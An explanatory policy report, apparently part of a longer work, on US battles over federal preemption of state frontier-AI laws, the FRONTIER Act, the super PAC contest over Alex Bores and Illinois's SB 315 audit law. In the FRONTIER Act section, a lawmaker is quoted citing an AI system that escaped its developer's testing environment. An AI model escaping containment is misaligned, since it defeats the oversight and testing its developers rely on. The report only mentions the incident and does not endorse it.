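The coalition against the moratorium was much broader than the one behind SB 53. It included Republican governors and attorneys general, who had no part in passing SB 53 and in many cases no interest in frontier models. Its members could have different concerns, such as state sovereignty for a governor or chatbots for a parent, because they only had to agree that Congress should delete a clause. SB 53's supporters had to agree on a text that a majority of legislators and Governor Newsom would accept, and to reach it they gave up audits and protection for contractors.

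Because of this difference, safety advocates can't conclude from the 99 to 1 vote that Republican state officials would support a strict frontier law in their own states, even though those officials were reliable allies against a federal ban on state laws.

### What the developers wanted

In March 2025, before the moratorium reached Congress, OpenAI suggested in its recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan that companies should get relief from state AI laws in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Chris Lehane made a similar proposal to Newsom in August. Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models in its comments on the plan.

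Andreessen Horowitz published a roadmap for federal legislation in December 2025. The firm wanted Congress to govern how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses. The roadmap extended the interstate commerce argument the firm had made against SB 1047.

Meta and Microsoft took less part in the public argument. Microsoft's position is the less clear of the two, because its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea of banning state regulation in the same month that the company's lobbyists were reportedly seeking such a ban.

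The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, made the most detailed economic case for preemption. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

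Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of these had nothing to do with frontier models. The largest developers must comply with the frontier laws of California and New York, but the two texts are nearly identical, so the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on these developers.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Dario Amodei argued in a June 2025 New York Times essay that it was too blunt. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead, and accepted that it could replace state laws. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the other developers about what Congress had to enact before overriding the states.

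Anthropic had its own interest in a federal standard, since a national law limited to transparency would have protected it, as much as OpenAI or Google, from the ban on dangerous releases in New York's original bill. But its position was less favorable to the industry than theirs, because Anthropic rejected a ten-year exemption that would also have benefited it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

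In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, looked for a way to put preemption into the defence bill, which is hard to block over a single clause because Congress passes one every year. Trump publicly endorsed the idea. State attorneys general and legislators wrote to Congress again, and Republican governors, including Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Republican leaders gave up the attempt in early December.

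Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband programme money left over after they have paid for building networks. Cruz had tried to use the same programme as leverage.

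Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute. But Trump could still pressure states to drop their laws by suing over them and withholding funds, and some legislators would give in before a court ruled.

The order also asked for a proposal to Congress but told its drafters not to seek preemption of state child-safety laws, presumably a lesson from the moratorium's defeat. The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, EPIC criticised it as "light on protection". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership but warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite lawsuits.

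The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then tried a different legal route. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about implied preemption. Under this doctrine, a state law gives way if it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never explicitly said so. The FTC reasoned that Colorado's AI Act could conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

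The theory behind this, outlined earlier in Trump's order, is that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination may be forcing it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. The theory is of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law regulates what models may answer. EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. Policy statements don't bind courts, and in late November 2026 Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the theory as something to watch for.

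### Colorado and Utah

Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled. Unlike SB 53, the state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

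The lawsuits probably hastened the rewrite, but they weren't its only cause. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. Colorado was an easy target because Polis agreed with part of the criticism.

Utah is a better test of federal pressure on frontier laws, because its bill closely resembled California's. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, wrote HB 286. It used California's threshold of 10^26 operations, placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, and gave them 15 days to report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, and given whistleblowers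 a right to sue.

A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it and would bring it back in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

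The White House stopped HB 286 with a letter, without a lawsuit or a funding cut. The letter helps explain what the administration meant by "minimally burdensome." Apart from the child protection plan, the bill would have required little of large developers that California didn't already require, yet the White House judged that no amendment could fix it.

Defying the White House on AI doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Primaries depend on many local matters, but the result at least shows that a Republican could do so and win.

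Industry appeals for uniformity had less effect in Democratic states. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite Trump's order.

### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It paired preemption with federal rules, as Amodei had suggested a year earlier. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

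Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to the freeze. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. Fiefia told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes all six. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said the bill was imperfect but could become law.

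The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report on each new model and to report serious incidents. Large frontier developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The act defines these developers differently from California, as those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. This definition would cover the well-funded developers with little revenue that escape the main duties in California and New York.

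A third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must also retain a federally licensed verifier, who judges whether their safety measures are good enough.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
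| Contents of safety frameworks | Topics set by statute | Topics set by statute | Minimum requirements set by a federal official |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | As in SB 53 | Always reportable |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation for each day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
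| Government power to halt a model | None | None | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |

The bill restores several provisions that developers and governors had removed from the state bills. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a dangerous model for 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 days. The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would give developers some protection from improvised federal orders.

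The licensed verifiers would have limited power. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable risk. If a verifier found a serious weakness, the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to file that response, but sets no penalty for leaving the weakness in place. The verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would weaken their incentive to be careful.

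The July bill was also weaker than the June draft in two respects. The draft required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its framework was adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but the bill requires this only of the third tier. The draft also contained whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, and the bill has none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised this omission and the preemption clause.

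### What the July bill would have taken from the states

The July bill replaced the three-year freeze with a permanent but much narrower one. Its section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

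The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill was aimed at. California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing "new" because it was already in force, but the summary would count against that reading. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls outside the three areas the bill would override.

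The bill also bars states from regulating developers that the bill itself doesn't regulate. Its federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects the developer of any AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, which was Newsom's stated worry in 2024, no state could require its developer to report on catastrophic risk. The federal official in charge could not extend the federal rules to it either, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

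The bill also had a timing problem, because Section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and begin audits. During that year, states might have been unable to enforce their own rules while most of the federal ones did not yet apply. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing of AI, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and it is hard to see a fair objection developers could raise.

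State attorneys general could still have opted in to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would have taken precedence.

### The change to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the bill that replaces the bar with floor preemption, which overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

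A federal floor would suit the incremental strategy much better. The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, but the state's legislature could still add stricter audits or restore protection for contractors. It would be hard to decide which law is stricter, though, if a state set a shorter deadline for reports but defined incidents more narrowly. The answer could depend on whether a court compares whole laws or single clauses, and developers could spend years litigating that question.

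A federal floor removes most of preemption's appeal for the industry. Schruers told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and a floor would produce one only if states chose not to go further. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill, even though that bill would have overridden the state laws. At the December panel, Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest protections in any state, which would leave states less reason to exceed the federal law.

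The bill has not come to a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed in September that the House had referred it to two committees. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes. She may go ahead without him, since Democrats take control of Congress in January. The bill lapses when this Congress ends, so she would have to reintroduce it.

Without Obernolte, a Republican, the bill would lose its claim to be bipartisan, and she would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump would also have to sign it, unless two thirds of both houses overrode his veto. His White House called Utah's modest bill unfixable, so he has little obvious reason to approve a law that protects stricter laws in California and New York.

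## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Andreessen Horowitz and other investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws funded a super PAC called Leading the Future. In November 2025, it chose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent more trying to elect him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

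### Leading the Future

The fund's backers launched it in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national elections and to oppose politicians they thought were holding the industry back. Under its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), the fund opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to lead in AI, "and those who support that agenda".

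Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* noted. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, came from Fairshake. The group pays for most of its advertising through two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

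The network claims to have raised far more money than its filings show. In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By late November, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* found $80.8 million in the federal filings of the whole network. The difference may consist of pledges or of gifts to Build American AI, but no public record shows which.

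Four people gave nearly all of the disclosed money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The only company among the main fund's top donors is the AI search firm Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, is also on the fund's own list of main donors, according to NOTUS, but he gave much less than those four.

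Whether the founders or the firm paid makes little difference for Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm had openly campaigned for the same policies. The distinction matters more for OpenAI. The filings list no gift from the company itself, so opponents of Leading the Future go too far when they call it OpenAI's super PAC, as they tend to. But an opinion column on Common Dreams relays a report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, picked the fund's two leaders. If that is right, OpenAI was more involved in the fund than the donor list suggests.

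### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded the network Public First to counter Leading the Future. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, that funds the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a bipartisan Public First PAC. At the end of June 2026 the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

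Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the company complained at the time that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. In July the company gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) then stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first gift as money for candidates.

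The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but it does much less to limit what Public First can spend on elections, because Anthropic's money for education frees other donors' money for the PACs. Anthropic had also justified the first gift by citing its opponents' political spending, so it can hardly claim that the gift was unrelated to the elections.

Scripps News reported that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. That share seems too high, because the $80 million is a June figure and Anthropic announced its second gift on 21 July. Unless the June total included that gift, Anthropic's share was a quarter. Newsday reported that Carson told the Associated Press the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. According to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, he also said that employees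 of OpenAI, Google and X had donated.

Outsiders can't check either statement, because Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency, doesn't disclose its donors. Apart from Anthropic's gifts, the public knows less about who funded the group than about who funded Leading the Future.

Many people saw the two networks as stand-ins for the two companies. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told WYSU (2026) that their antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Carson instead called them "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters. Both descriptions are partly true, though employees didn't always side with their employers. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 donations to Bores's own campaign from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500.

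### Making an example of one legislator

According to Bores (2026) in The Nation, he got a call on 16 November 2025 telling him that the super PAC had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, he said, the figure was at least $10 million. The super PAC's leaders explained the choice by accusing him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, Newsio reported. Bores replied that people who were scared of a regulator who understood their business were "telling on themselves", according to Common Dreams.

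Targeting Bores made little sense as a way of changing votes in Congress. The district is one of the most Democratic in the country, so a Democrat was going to win it, and Bores's strongest rival had signed on to the same AI bill. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the district was an odd place for donors close to Trump to invest.

Targeting Bores makes more sense as deterrence. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, and no fund can fight them all. But many of those legislators hope to run for Congress, and a fund that ends one sponsor's career may discourage others from sponsoring AI bills. Bores was a suitable target because he had written a well-known bill and was running for an open seat that the primary would in effect decide. Fewer people vote in primaries, so each advertising dollar has more effect.

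Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade association Chamber of Progress, said the spending by both funds was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He said Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target, and Public First's was that such a person could count on political support.

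The attacks deter other legislators only if those legislators believe that the attacks reduce the target's vote and that they would be just as vulnerable. Public First set out to weaken the second belief. To do so, it had to spend enough that the next sponsor would expect help, even if it did not win every race.

Leading the Future may also have simply wanted to keep Bores out of Congress. He is a former computer engineer who wanted to write federal AI law, and one knowledgeable member can influence a bill by much more than their own vote. His defeat would have had some value to the fund even if it deterred no one else.

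### Why the advertisements were about Palantir

Before the first advertisements appeared, Bores predicted that they would have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). They instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose contracts with immigration authorities are unpopular with Democrats. Bores said that he had left during Trump's first term because of the company's immigration work. The attack was awkward for the fund because one of its donors had co-founded Palantir.

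An ad stating the super PAC's real objection to Bores, that he had regulated AI companies, would probably have helped him with Manhattan Democrats. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. AI also ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey, so even voters who agreed with the super PAC were unlikely to choose a member of Congress over AI policy.

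The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, had pointed out on the day of the announcement that Fairshake's advertisements also concealed what its donors wanted. The method relies on voters hearing whatever they will dislike most about the candidate, while politicians read in the press why the fund really targeted him.

The drawback for the fund is that if the Palantir advertisements were what hurt Bores, a legislator who never worked at Palantir has less to fear from sponsoring an AI bill. Most politicians have some weakness an opponent can exploit, but few have one so damaging in a Democratic primary.

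Later in the campaign, the fund also accused Anthropic of buying Bores. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups" it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals took up the attack. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Public First's spending made the charge more believable, so its support also did Bores some harm.

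### Whether the threat changed the RAISE Act

The fund announced its target five months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act and a month before Governor Hochul signed it, so the fund could in principle have influenced the final text.

The fund had no part in the cuts made before the June vote, such as the removal of outside audits, because it did not yet exist. Its influence on the later changes is harder to judge. According to Bores, the fund raised its threat to at least $10 million around 7 December, and Hochul sent her redline two days later.

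The industry's requests for California's text explain the redline better than the super PAC campaign does, although the coincidence is suggestive. In its statements about Bores, Leading the Future attacked his bill as a whole and did not ask for any particular clause, so nothing in the redline can be traced to the group. Hochul was also up for election in 2026, and a fund that planned to spend on state races might have worried her, but there is no firm evidence that it did.

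If the threat was meant to make Bores retreat, it failed. He and Senator Gounardes rejected the redline and won several concessions. The attack may even have strengthened his resolve, since a candidate whom the industry was attacking over his AI bill needed it to become law.

The fund had spent about $2 million against Bores by early March 2026. It spent more than $6 million after that, when the text of the RAISE Act was settled or nearly so. According to the Associated Press, the fund had accepted the modified act but had not forgiven Bores. Most of its spending therefore can't have been aimed at the act, and must have been meant to hurt Bores's chances of getting into Congress, to influence other legislators, or both.

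### The money for and against Bores

At first the attackers far outspent the defenders. This had reversed by the end.

| By | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $0.6 million | $1.95 million |
| 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| The primary, 23 June | $19.4 million | $8.2 million |

The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and the June figures from its tracker of federal filings. The final total for Bores comes from The Verge Today, which credits Transformer. More than two thirds of the money for Bores arrived in the last three weeks, so for most of the campaign he had far less help than the final total suggests.

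Published totals for Bores's side differ because they cover different committees. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the total at roughly $13 million, which covers only Public First's network. Rogelberg's total of $19 million includes every pro-Bores committee backed by technology money.

Filings show that by 4 June the Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3 million on Bores, while two other committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent $1.9 million and nearly $600,000 respectively. A fourth committee, Guardrails Alliance, joined in the last week. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million, which he said was a response to "OpenAI's threats to make examples" of such candidates. A gap of about $6 million between the two totals is therefore plausible.

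The reported spending for Bores may include duplicates. In the list of the committees' reported payments in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, the Jobs and Democracy PAC's digital advertising purchases for exactly $294,142 appear six times in three days, and those for $114,285 appear five times in one day. The PAC's entries for Bores from 12 to 18 June total about $4.2 million. If every repeated sum was a single purchase reported more than once, the true figure is nearer $1.7 million, but if the PAC split its orders into equal parts, the higher figure is correct. The totals for Bores may therefore be too high by a couple of million dollars, which would not change who outspent whom.

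Outside money also came from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, which spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Its spending and the $8.2 million spent against Bores total $18.2 million, nearly as much as the groups on Bores's side reported spending. The campaigns also ran their own advertising.

### How Bores came close

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Encode supported the RAISE Act, so Calvin had a reason to make Bores's later rise look dramatic, but other early figures roughly match his account.

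In March the two funds each gave Transformer a poll. Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had Bores at 11 percent, behind Schlossberg at 23 and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, at 13. Lasher had 6 percent. A poll for Conway's own campaign also had Bores at 11. All three polls came from interested parties, and prediction markets heavily favoured Lasher at the time. By May, an independent Emerson College poll had Bores and Lasher close together, according to AIChief.

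Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to about 35 for Bores, and Schlossberg finished a distant third. Calvin said "the backlash" against the attacks had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Before the vote, WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* had similarly suggested that Bores's opponents had turned him from an obscure candidate into a champion of AI regulation.

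The attacks made Bores famous. National newspapers followed his campaign for months, which is unusual for an Assembly member, and he used the attention to argue that powerful people feared him. It is less clear how many votes this won him. Lasher started even lower in Leading the Future's own poll, and he gained more than Bores did without any AI company attacking him. Much of both men's gains must have come from undecided voters and people who had supported weaker candidates. Bores also had $19 million of friendly advertising, which would have raised his vote even if there had been no backlash. But he probably would not have received most of that money without the attacks.

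Lasher had strong advantages of his own. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him, as did Bloomberg and Hochul, who had just rewritten Bores's bill. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores.

### What each side made of the result

Leading the Future said little about Bores's defeat. When asked about it, Vlasto told Axios that the fund would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as an admission that the fund had not caused the defeat. The fund could equally have been tactful, because boasting about defeating a popular Democrat would have annoyed the members of Congress it hoped to work with. NOTUS counted the race as one of the fund's first victories in a competitive election.

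Before the vote, Public First's Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". He was right about Lasher's record, and Lasher also supports a moratorium on new data centres. But Public First spent $13 million supporting Bores, which would have been odd if it had no preference between them. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and said in his concession speech that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him.

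On the night he won, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

Kovacevich thought that neither fund had got what it wanted. Public First couldn't claim, as it had hoped to, that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future had defeated Bores but got another supporter of regulation in his place. Kovacevich's judgement is useful because he found fault with both sides' results, but he isn't neutral. His group, Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, and he blamed the whole contest on Anthropic, saying he didn't think "any of this would have happened necessarily" without its efforts to advance such laws.

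That explanation fits California better than New York. Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, but the RAISE Act was not its bill. Bores consulted both OpenAI and Anthropic while writing it, and Anthropic first gave to Public First Action three months after Leading the Future targeted Bores.

### What other legislators could learn from it

One race isn't enough to determine how the attacks affected the result. Bores might have lost by more without the publicity, or won without the Palantir advertisements. Spending on both sides rose together, which makes the effects of each side's spending even harder to separate.

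Bores lost to his main opponent, who had co-sponsored the same frontier AI bill, so support for regulation clearly did not prevent a candidate from winning in that district. Leading a bill was riskier than signing one, because the fund attacked the bill's author and left the co-sponsor alone. If legislators drew that lesson, the fund may have discouraged them from sponsoring frontier AI bills without reducing the number of votes for those bills. That would still hurt efforts to pass such laws, since the sponsor has to negotiate with governors and companies over every clause.

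Leading the Future did not run another attack on this scale. According to Citation Needed's tally to late November 2026, the $8.2 million it spent against Bores made up 22 percent of the network's campaign spending and essentially all of its spending against candidates. The sum was less than the $10 million it had promised. The fund may have concluded that the attack had backfired, found no other bill sponsor worth attacking, or decided that one example was enough. Kovacevich thought another such contest was unlikely because the funds usually back incumbents, who nearly always win.

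## Illinois, and OpenAI's turn towards stronger state laws in 2026

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, two weeks after Alex Bores lost his primary. Legislators took most of the text from California's SB 53. They also required yearly independent audits, which California had cut from SB 53 and New York's sponsors had dropped from the RAISE Act.

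The incremental strategy depends on a modest law making a stronger one easier to pass. SB 315 tested this on audits, an issue on which the industry had already won twice. The bill passed with its audit requirement intact and with the support of OpenAI, which a year earlier had asked California to accept other commitments in place of the state's own rules.

### What the auditors do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety.

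The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read the material on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, but the act gives them no clear right to the full report.

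Illinois starts its audits two years earlier than California's abandoned clause would have and lets the public read part of the report. But unlike California's clause, the Illinois law doesn't explicitly require auditors to judge whether a developer's policy is clear enough for anyone to tell if it has been followed.

Neither version requires the auditor to judge whether the policy is good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He said the next step was outside assessment of the risks themselves. The developer also chooses its auditor, so it can replace one it finds too strict. As in California, it can still rewrite its framework, though an audit makes it harder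 to break a promise quietly and rewrite it afterwards.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has violated the act before. The same limits apply if it fails to follow its own framework, and an unfavourable audit would give the Attorney General evidence of the failure.

Illinois otherwise combined the New York and California laws. It took the 72-hour reporting deadline, the penalties and the registration of large developers from New York, and the whistleblower protection from California. It also copied the narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights that appears in both.

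Dougherty wrote that New York already required a single audit, but New York requires none. Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable to the Illinois audits in either state's law. Dougherty also wrote that the Illinois act takes effect in 2028, but only its framework and audit requirements start then. The rest applies from January 2027.

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 started as a shell, a nearly empty bill that Illinois leaders file early so that legislators can fill it in later. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the new text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors.

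Most of the bargaining came before the new text. Senators had held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, according to Moore (2026) in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. Edly-Allen had first sponsored the Senate version of a stricter House bill, HB 4705, which Anthropic supported. That bill would also have required large developers to report safety incidents involving children and to keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use.

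Moore reported that Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks, but did not name who had set the red lines. The child protection duties were therefore among the provisions given up to reach agreement, as the audits had been in California. Anthropic is unlikely to have objected to the duties, because it had backed the stricter bill.

It is unclear when audits became part of SB 315. Edly-Allen had filed a bill with the same title in February, and the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) describes frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster called ILCompute, but no audits. The news site Transformer traced SB 315 to a different February bill, SB 3261, which may have included audits from the start.

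At a committee hearing on 20 May, TechNet, one of the associations that had opposed SB 53, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said that Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The complaint is reasonable, because the act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and these exist for company accounts but barely exist for the safety of AI models. The delay until 2028 gives the profession some time to write them.

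A similar complaint in California had helped get the audits removed. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill with its audits, so a trade association could not claim to speak for the companies that would have to pay for them. Illinois also had less to lose because none of the largest developers has its headquarters there, whereas Newsom had reason to worry about an industry based in his own state.

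President Trump's threats against state AI laws had little effect in Illinois. Edly-Allen told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. Three months earlier in Utah, where Republicans hold the legislature, a White House letter had been enough to stop a similar bill that did not require audits.

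### The rival bill on liability

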